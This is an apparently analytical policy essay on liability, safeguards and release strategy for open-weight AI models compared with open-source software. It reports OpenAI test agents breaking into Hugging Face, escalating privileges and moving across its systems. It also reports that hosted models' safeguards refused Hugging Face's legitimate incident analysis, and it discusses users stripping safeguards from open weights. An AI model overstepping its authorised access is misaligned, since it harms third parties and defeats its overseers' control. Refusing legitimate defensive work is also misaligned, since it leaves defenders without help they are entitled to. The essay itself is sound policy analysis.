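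Open-source developers have persuaded California's legislators to apply a similar principle. A 2025 law required providers of operating systems, such as Windows, to ask users their age when they set up an account and to make an age range available to apps. Slater explains that many versions of Linux have no central accounts, and that the law also seemed to cover people who had only contributed code. After open-source groups objected, legislators revised the law to exclude software components and anyone who distributes an operating system under a licence that lets people copy, share and modify it.

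Slater concludes that duties should reflect what a party knows and controls. Exempting open-source operating systems from age checks does little harm, because the companies behind the most popular operating systems still have to check ages, and people who switch to Linux only avoid giving their age. A similar exemption for open-weight models could do more harm, because a gang can choose whichever model has the fewest restrictions and could use it to attack a city's water supply.

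### Could only large companies afford it?

Many supporters of open models fear that liability would leave only the largest companies able to release weights. They raised this objection to California's SB 1047, a 2024 AI safety bill that never became law. A writer in Reason, a libertarian magazine, complained that the bill would hold developers liable for other people's harmful modifications without explaining which safeguards would be enough. A developer unsure of what the law required might well keep its weights private.

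From the New World's *Making SB 1047 Illegal* proposes nearly the opposite rule. Courts would presume that the user, not the developer, was responsible for misuse unless the victim showed otherwise. This would protect small developers and be easy to apply. But Ruth would have to overcome the presumption before she could recover anything from Tarn, and the user presumed responsible would be a gang that nobody could find. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI argues that developers should be liable even if nobody can prove that a particular dangerous ability was foreseeable, because developers understand the risks best.

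Legislators can also exempt small developers. A California State Assembly committee's analysis of a later AI safety bill described an amendment that limited the bill's duties to developers with at least $100 million in annual revenue, to avoid overburdening start-ups. Another amendment required developers to disclose whether they could still shut down a model under their control in an emergency. Such disclosure takes developers little effort, and the public would learn from it which models nobody can withdraw.

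The catastrophic harm bill exempts universities and covers only developers that have carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ calculations. The product liability bill is broader because it also covers developers below that threshold if they develop or control a sufficiently dangerous model. A small company that fine-tuned a powerful model for medical research could therefore count as a manufacturer, with the same record-keeping duties as OpenAI.

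Exempting small developers also has drawbacks. Training methods keep improving, so building a model of a given ability takes less computing power each year, and a start-up's model could eventually be as useful to the gang as Tarn's. Start-ups are also the developers most likely to go bankrupt after a disaster. The fairest solution may be to exempt models that tests show to be fairly harmless, whoever made them, and to help small developers pay for the tests. A start-up whose model failed the tests would then have to find insurance or keep the weights private, as a large company would.

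## What the cases share and where software and models differ

Many proposals would make AI developers pay for harm because open-weight models can hurt people who never chose to use them, but so can open-source software. The table compares the cases on the four questions from the first section and on whether the user wants the safeguard.

| Case | Who could have prevented the harm? | Who paid for prevention? | Who was hurt? | Could a repair reach the copies in use? | Does the user want the safeguard? |
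|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed (OpenSSL) | OpenSSL's developers and the companies using the code | Almost nobody until afterwards | Websites and their visitors | Most within weeks, some old devices never | Yes |
| XZ Utils | Linux distributors and companies that shipped it | Nobody; a volunteer maintained it unpaid | Nobody, as far as anyone knows | Yes, within days | Yes |
| Equifax breach (Apache Struts) | Equifax | Volunteers, who wrote the patch | About 147 million people | Yes, but Equifax overlooked a copy | Yes |
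| Log4Shell (Log4j) | Log4j's maintainers and the companies using it | Mostly volunteers | Organisations, and people who lost services | Only where someone knew of the copy | Yes |
| PHP2Shell (PHP) | PHP's security team | A foundation, a German agency, AI companies and volunteers | Mainly people cut off from websites | Yes for supported versions, rarely for old ones | Yes |
| Malicious model files | Hosting sites and users | Hugging Face and security companies | Mainly the users | No, but a site can stop new downloads | Yes |
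| Sexual deepfakes (Stable Diffusion) | The developers, before release | Stability AI, once an unfiltered version was already public | The people depicted | No | Offenders don't |
| gpt-oss and Kimi K3.1 Pro | The developers, before release | OpenAI and Moonshot | No known victims, but criminals' targets are at risk | No | Criminals don't |

### Harm to outsiders

Harm to third parties does not distinguish models from software, because it occurs with both. The people whose data Equifax lost had no say in whether the company used Struts, just as a woman has no say in whether her neighbour downloads Stable Diffusion.

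It doesn't separate open models from hosted ones either. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI said the agents were its own models, which it had been testing for hacking ability, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI AI Models Breach Hugging Face During Security Test*. They exploited a previously unknown flaw, gave themselves more privileges and moved from one system to another. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports that OpenAI's investigation mainly blamed a research model that the company had never released and was running with reduced safeguards.

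Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agents accessed some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign that they had altered any public model. Damage from an altered model could have spread to anyone who downloaded it.

Hugging Face had neither made nor chosen OpenAI's research model, so it was a third party. OpenAI could have prevented the breach fairly easily. Its technical report found that the safeguards on its public products would have recognised the agents' behaviour as unsafe. Hugging Face suffered because the test ran without them.

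Two members of Congress cited the breach when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* explains that the bill would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. Developers would also have to report certain serious incidents, but only those "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The breach happened during a test, so OpenAI might not have had to report it.

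The power to shut a model down still matters. OpenAI could stop its agents and change how it ran later tests, but it could have done neither if a criminal had been running the same model from downloaded weights.

### Does the user want the safeguard?

In their 2024 post for the US cybersecurity agency CISA, Cable and Black complained that the debate about open models had focused on people who misuse them. They thought harms that users don't want deserved equal attention and were easier to prevent, because users will cooperate. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications policy, made the same point in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024).

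When users intend harm, Cable and Black expected them to get around many of a model's protections. They therefore recommended other measures as well, such as support for victims of fake intimate images. Against cyberattacks, they thought the best approach was to write software that resists the most common attacks. This is good advice, but it moves work from the companies that release models to the people who write software. Some of those people are volunteers, like Log4j's maintainers, and a model's developer has no obligation to pay them.

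When users want a safeguard, the market usually provides some of it, but often too little. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to a hosted model to several competing companies. Its example is travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each agency over the price of access. Each agency can add its own safety training before it competes for customers.

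The agencies bear the cost of accidents, so they will pay more for a safer model. But bargaining gives the provider only part of what its work is worth to them. Suppose extra safety training costs the provider $1 million and would save the agencies $1.5 million. If the provider can raise its fees by only half of the saving, it collects $750,000 and loses $250,000, so it may not do the training even though the industry as a whole would gain. The agencies, however, tend to spend more on their own safety training than would maximise the industry's profit, because each is trying to take customers from the others.

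Tsoy finds that a legal minimum for safety increases investment, but that a strict one reduces profits and could drive the provider out of the market. The model covers fairly minor errors and considers only the agencies and their customers. It also assumes the provider charges for access. A developer that gives its weights away has no fee to raise, so it probably has even less reason to do the extra training unless it profits in some other way.

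None of this helps when the user wants the harm and would rather pay to have the safeguard removed.

Some software has users like this too. Metasploit is a free toolkit for breaking into computers, which defenders use to test their own systems and criminals can use to attack other people's. *Untangling AI Openness* (2026), a law review article by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, gives the example of Signal, a messaging app that publishes most of its code but keeps its spam filter private because spammers would read the code and adjust. Openness helps a safeguard when everyone who reads the code wants the safeguard to work.

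The main difference is therefore between harms that users want protection from and harms that users cause to others, and both software and models can involve either kind. Users want protection from malicious model files, just as they did from Heartbleed. But harm caused by users is much more common with models. The harm in the five software cases came from flaws or a planted backdoor, and removing these made the software better for everyone who used it honestly, whereas a copy of Stable Diffusion with no security flaws could still be used to make deepfakes.

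### Can a repair reach the copies that matter?

Open-source software also often remains unpatched after a fix is released. Some devices were still vulnerable to Heartbleed eight years after the patch, and many old copies of PHP will never be patched.

Who still has an unrepaired copy matters more. If 97% of the people who run a program install a patch, an attacker who tries their machines at random will succeed on only 3% of them. But if 97% of an image model's users switch to a version that can't make fake nudes, the switch won't prevent any fake nudes if the remaining 3% includes everyone who wanted to make them.

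Honest users have trouble repairing models too, which weakens the popular comparison with open-source software. When Meta released one of its Llama models, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg compared it to Linux and argued that open models would follow the same path and be safer than closed ones. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, partly agree, because outsiders can test an open-weight model and publish what they find.

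But open-source software improves mainly because outsiders can change it. The chipmakers Intel and AMD regularly send Linux the code it needs to run well on their hardware, which benefits every other user of those chips. Developers who disagree with a project's direction can also take its code and start a separate version, or fork. Nobel and colleagues argue that neither contributing improvements nor forking works properly with weights alone. Outsiders can fine-tune the model, but they can't retrain it from scratch without the original data, which they can't recover from the weights. If a flaw comes from the training, users may have to ask the developer to fix it, as they would with a closed model. They also have to redo their own changes whenever the developer publishes a new version.

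People have shared thousands of modified image models online, and most of the modifications add an ability. For example, a hobbyist can teach a model to draw a particular actress from a set of her photographs. Removing an ability reliably is much harder, so outsiders are better at undoing a developer's precautions than at correcting a developer's mistakes.

### Who can still act after a release?

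Almost anyone can help secure open-source software after its release, though they may all wait for one another to act. An outsider can find a flaw, as Andres Freund did with XZ Utils. Maintainers can patch it, distributors can pass the patch on, and each company can install the patch to protect its own customers.

The developer of an open-weight model loses most of its influence on the day of release, and fewer people can replace it. Hosting sites can remove copies, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as a significant obstacle for many casual wrongdoers. But sometimes there is no central site to ask. NTIA gives the example of the French company Mistral, which released a model through BitTorrent, where files pass directly between users' computers.

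Companies that rent out computers may have more influence over the largest models. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running Kimi K3, according to Commey. Few criminals own that many, so most would have to rent them or pay someone else who runs the model. If anybody noticed the misuse, a court or the police could order the company to cut them off. Such orders would not stop misuse of Stable Diffusion, which runs on a home computer, and they will help less as smaller models become more capable.

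Nobel and colleagues see a wider problem with the software analogy. Lawmakers dealing with open-source software could concentrate on the source code and its publishers. An AI system also depends on chips, training data, weights, the instructions an application gives the model, and several other components, and different companies often control them. Each can be more or less open, and opening one may make people safer while opening another puts them at risk. For example, publishing a model's safety tests helps outsiders judge it, while publishing its weights lets them remove its safeguards.

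They argue that the law currently encourages the wrong kind of openness. Publishing safety tests gives victims evidence to use in court, as Ramakrishnan also warned. Publishing weights is the hardest release to reverse, yet it may carry the least legal risk because the developer can argue that it no longer controls what people do with the weights.

Nobel and colleagues also argue that the companies behind open models have different motives from the people who built the open-source movement. Meta gave Llama away hoping to make it an industry standard and to undercut competitors that charge for access. But companies now pay for much of the work on open-source software too, as the article acknowledges, which weakens the contrast. It is more useful to compare what individual publishers can afford. Lasse Collin could not have paid for a security audit of XZ Utils, whereas Moonshot could afford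 to test Kimi K3 properly before releasing it.

If the developer doesn't prevent a harm, the people exposed to it have to protect themselves. Someone who installs a patch is protected against every attack on that flaw, whichever model the attacker used, but no such patch exists for a woman whose photograph is online. Bengio and colleagues call society's ability to withstand such harms resilience, and they explain that people invest too little in it because the benefits are spread widely. Developers have limited reason to fund it, since they bear only some of the potential losses.

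The sums available vary enormously. The British government's AI Security Institute has offered up to £4 million in grants for protecting society against harm from AI, while private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, to be split between resilience and other causes.

### Open weights in defenders' hands

The Hugging Face breach is also good evidence that open weights can help defenders. The company needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to find out what the intruders had done. Commey reports that it first tried leading hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then did the analysis on its own machines with Z.AI's GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. This also kept the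 stolen credentials and other evidence away from outside providers.

Privacy is a common reason for defenders to prefer open weights. NTIA notes that organisations can use them to look for threats in sensitive data without sending the data to anyone. Defenders can also practise against the tools that foreign hackers are likely to use.

It is harder to say how much Hugging Face gained, because nobody has measured how often hosted models refuse this sort of work, or how quickly a provider would have lifted the restriction if the company had asked. Hugging Face recommended that providers keep their safeguards and that defenders have a suitable model of their own ready for emergencies. Commey suggests that providers could instead set up an emergency service for investigators whose identity they have checked. That would work well for a hospital group or a national response team, but a volunteer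 who maintains a small library would probably not qualify.

### Does withholding a model delay the wrong people?

Commey builds a mathematical model around this problem. A developer has finished training an AI model that is useful for both attack and defence, and it chooses one of four policies:

- keep the model hosted, or limit it to approved users
- give it to selected defenders first, and publish the weights later
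- publish the weights now, with safeguards that users can remove
- publish the weights now, with almost no restrictions.

The developer chooses the policy that gives it the highest value of

profit − *χ* × expected harm

where *χ* is the share of the harm that the developer itself bears. If *χ* is 0, it ignores the harm completely, and if *χ* is 1, it counts every dollar.

Suppose a developer would earn $50 million by hosting its model and $60 million by publishing the weights, which would attract customers to its other products. Hosting would cause $10 million of harm and publishing would cause $100 million. A developer that bore all of the harm would host the model, since it would make $40 million by hosting and lose $40 million by publishing. A developer that bore 5% of the harm would net $49.5 million by hosting and $55 million by publishing, so it would publish. It would host the model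 only if it bore more than about 11% of the harm.

A developer can also restrict a model too much, because the formula leaves out most of the good that a release does for others. Suppose a different developer would earn $50 million by hosting and $40 million by publishing. For everyone else, publishing would be worth $35 million more than hosting, after subtracting the harm. Society as a whole, including the developer, would gain $25 million from publication, but the developer would lose $10 million, so it keeps the weights private. Commey points out that such a company may be protecting its subscription income and its customers' dependence on it, whether or not the restriction makes anybody safer.

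Liability could prevent the first mistake by raising *χ*. It would do little about the second, because a court is very unlikely to make a developer pay for an attack that its unpublished model might have stopped. A government could address the second mistake more directly by paying for defenders' access.

Commey then asks whom a restriction delays. Sophisticated adversaries, such as a foreign intelligence agency, may steal the weights, train a copy on the hosted model's outputs, or wait for a similar model from another country. Defenders can sometimes find a substitute too, but a small hospital has fewer ways to do so. In Commey's model, adversaries find a substitute at a rate of *λS* per year and defenders at a rate of *λD*, so their average waits are 1/*λS* and 1/*λD* years.

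Someone who gets access after *T* years keeps it from then on. Access now is worth more than access later, so Commey discounts future years at a rate *ρ*. Permanent access starting today is worth 1/*ρ* discounted years, and access starting after *T* years is worth e^(−*ρT*)/*ρ*. Averaging over all the possible waits gives *λ*/(*λ* + *ρ*) × 1/*ρ*. The advantage that a restriction gives adversaries over defenders is the difference between their two results:

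(1/*ρ*) × [*λS*/(*λS* + *ρ*) − *λD*/(*λD* + *ρ*)]

The advantage is positive whenever adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do. Commey's main example uses rates of 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. With a discount rate of 5% a year, chosen here for illustration, the advantage is 20 × (0.950 − 0.933), or about 0.33 discounted years, which is roughly a four-month lead. At Commey's own discount rate of 35%, it is about 0.18 discounted years.

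The formula compares only these two groups. Commey also considers opportunistic attackers, who would misuse a model that was free and easy to get but wouldn't go to much trouble for it. The table uses the 5% discount rate and assumes that these attackers cannot get a similar model another way.

| Group | Average wait if the developer restricts the model | Discounted years of access | Chance of having a substitute after one year | Increase in that chance if the developer publishes now |
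|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 1.05 years | 19.00 | 61% | 39 points |
| Defenders | 1.43 years | 18.67 | 50% | 50 points |
| Opportunistic attackers | No access | 0 | 0% | 100 points |

Publishing a model's weights helps defenders, such as hospitals, more than it helps intelligence agencies, which would probably have found a substitute anyway. But it helps opportunistic attackers most. Analysts will underestimate the danger of release if they leave out these attackers, and overestimate it if they consider no one else.

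Opportunistic attackers are also why removable safeguards can be worth having. In the main example, Commey assumes that default safeguards prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse and make the model 13% less useful for defence. The reasoning still counts against Moonshot's decision to publish a version of Kimi K3.1 Pro that refused nothing in the British tests.

Giving defenders early access works only if they finish protecting themselves before the public release and before adversaries find a substitute. In Commey's main example, defenders need an average of 0.4 years to protect themselves. At that speed, a six-month head start succeeds about 60% of the time. An 11-day head start, the time between Kimi K3's launch and the publication of its weights, succeeds about 7% of the time. Moonshot's hosted service was open to everyone during those 11 days, so defenders did not have exclusive access.

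Commey compared the four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards was best for society in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders in 31.3%, hosting or limited access in 18.3%, and publishing with almost no restrictions in 6.8%. These shares depend on the ranges of assumptions he chose. Hosting or limited access was best in 7.7% of combinations when he narrowed the ranges and in 32.3% when he widened them. Because the shares vary this much and nobody has measured the most important inputs, such as how long each group takes to find a substitute, the figures don't show that developers should usually publish.

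The model makes other simplifications. It assumes that people either have an adequate substitute or don't, although in practice a weaker AI model may do part of the job. It also assumes that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently, so no single leak can help both at once, and that selected defenders never pass the AI model on. Finally, it takes the severity of a catastrophe as given, so it can't settle disagreements about it.

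Perhaps the most important omission is the effect of one developer's decision on the next one's. How quickly adversaries find substitutes depends partly on what other developers publish, as Commey recognises when discussing DeepSeek. If every developer publishes because it expects adversaries to have something similar soon, those releases help bring that about.

### Does one more release matter?

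A similar difficulty affects the argument from marginal risk, that keeping a model private protects nobody if criminals can already download an equally good one. This is probably the strongest general argument for publishing weights. NTIA defines marginal risk as risk that is greater than it would be if the same kind of model stayed closed, greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines and smaller AI models, and beyond what models that are already public make possible.

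This is a sensible test for a government considering a restriction. Without it, officials might ban an open model for giving advice that anyone can find in a library. But NTIA warns that releasing an unsafe model isn't wise just because equally unsafe ones exist. Bengio and colleagues add that small increases in risk from one release to the next can add up to a large one.

The test can also fail without any gradual increase. Suppose five developers publish equally capable models in the same week, and criminals use them to steal $100 million a year. Each developer can truthfully say that its release made no difference, because the criminals would have used the other four models. If each is responsible only for the difference it made, nobody is responsible for the thefts, even though they would not have happened if all five had kept their weights private.

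One developer can't solve this by holding back, since it would lose customers and protect no one. A rule that applied to all five could work, so governments have a reason to judge similar releases together. The rule would have to cover developers in several countries, and both the United States and China would have to support it.

Comparing what models can do also misses differences in price. Commey cites estimates from Britain's AISI for running models through a long simulated cyberattack in July 2026. At advertised prices, an attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The models weren't equally good at it, but a criminal who can make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus may not need the best model. A new model that is much cheaper or refuses less can therefore add to the danger even if it can't do anything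 new.

Finally, the test depends on evidence that may come too late. In 2024 NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions, and recommended that the government monitor the risks. It recognised that evidence of a serious danger might appear only after the model's release. For an open model, that evidence is mainly useful for deciding on the next release.
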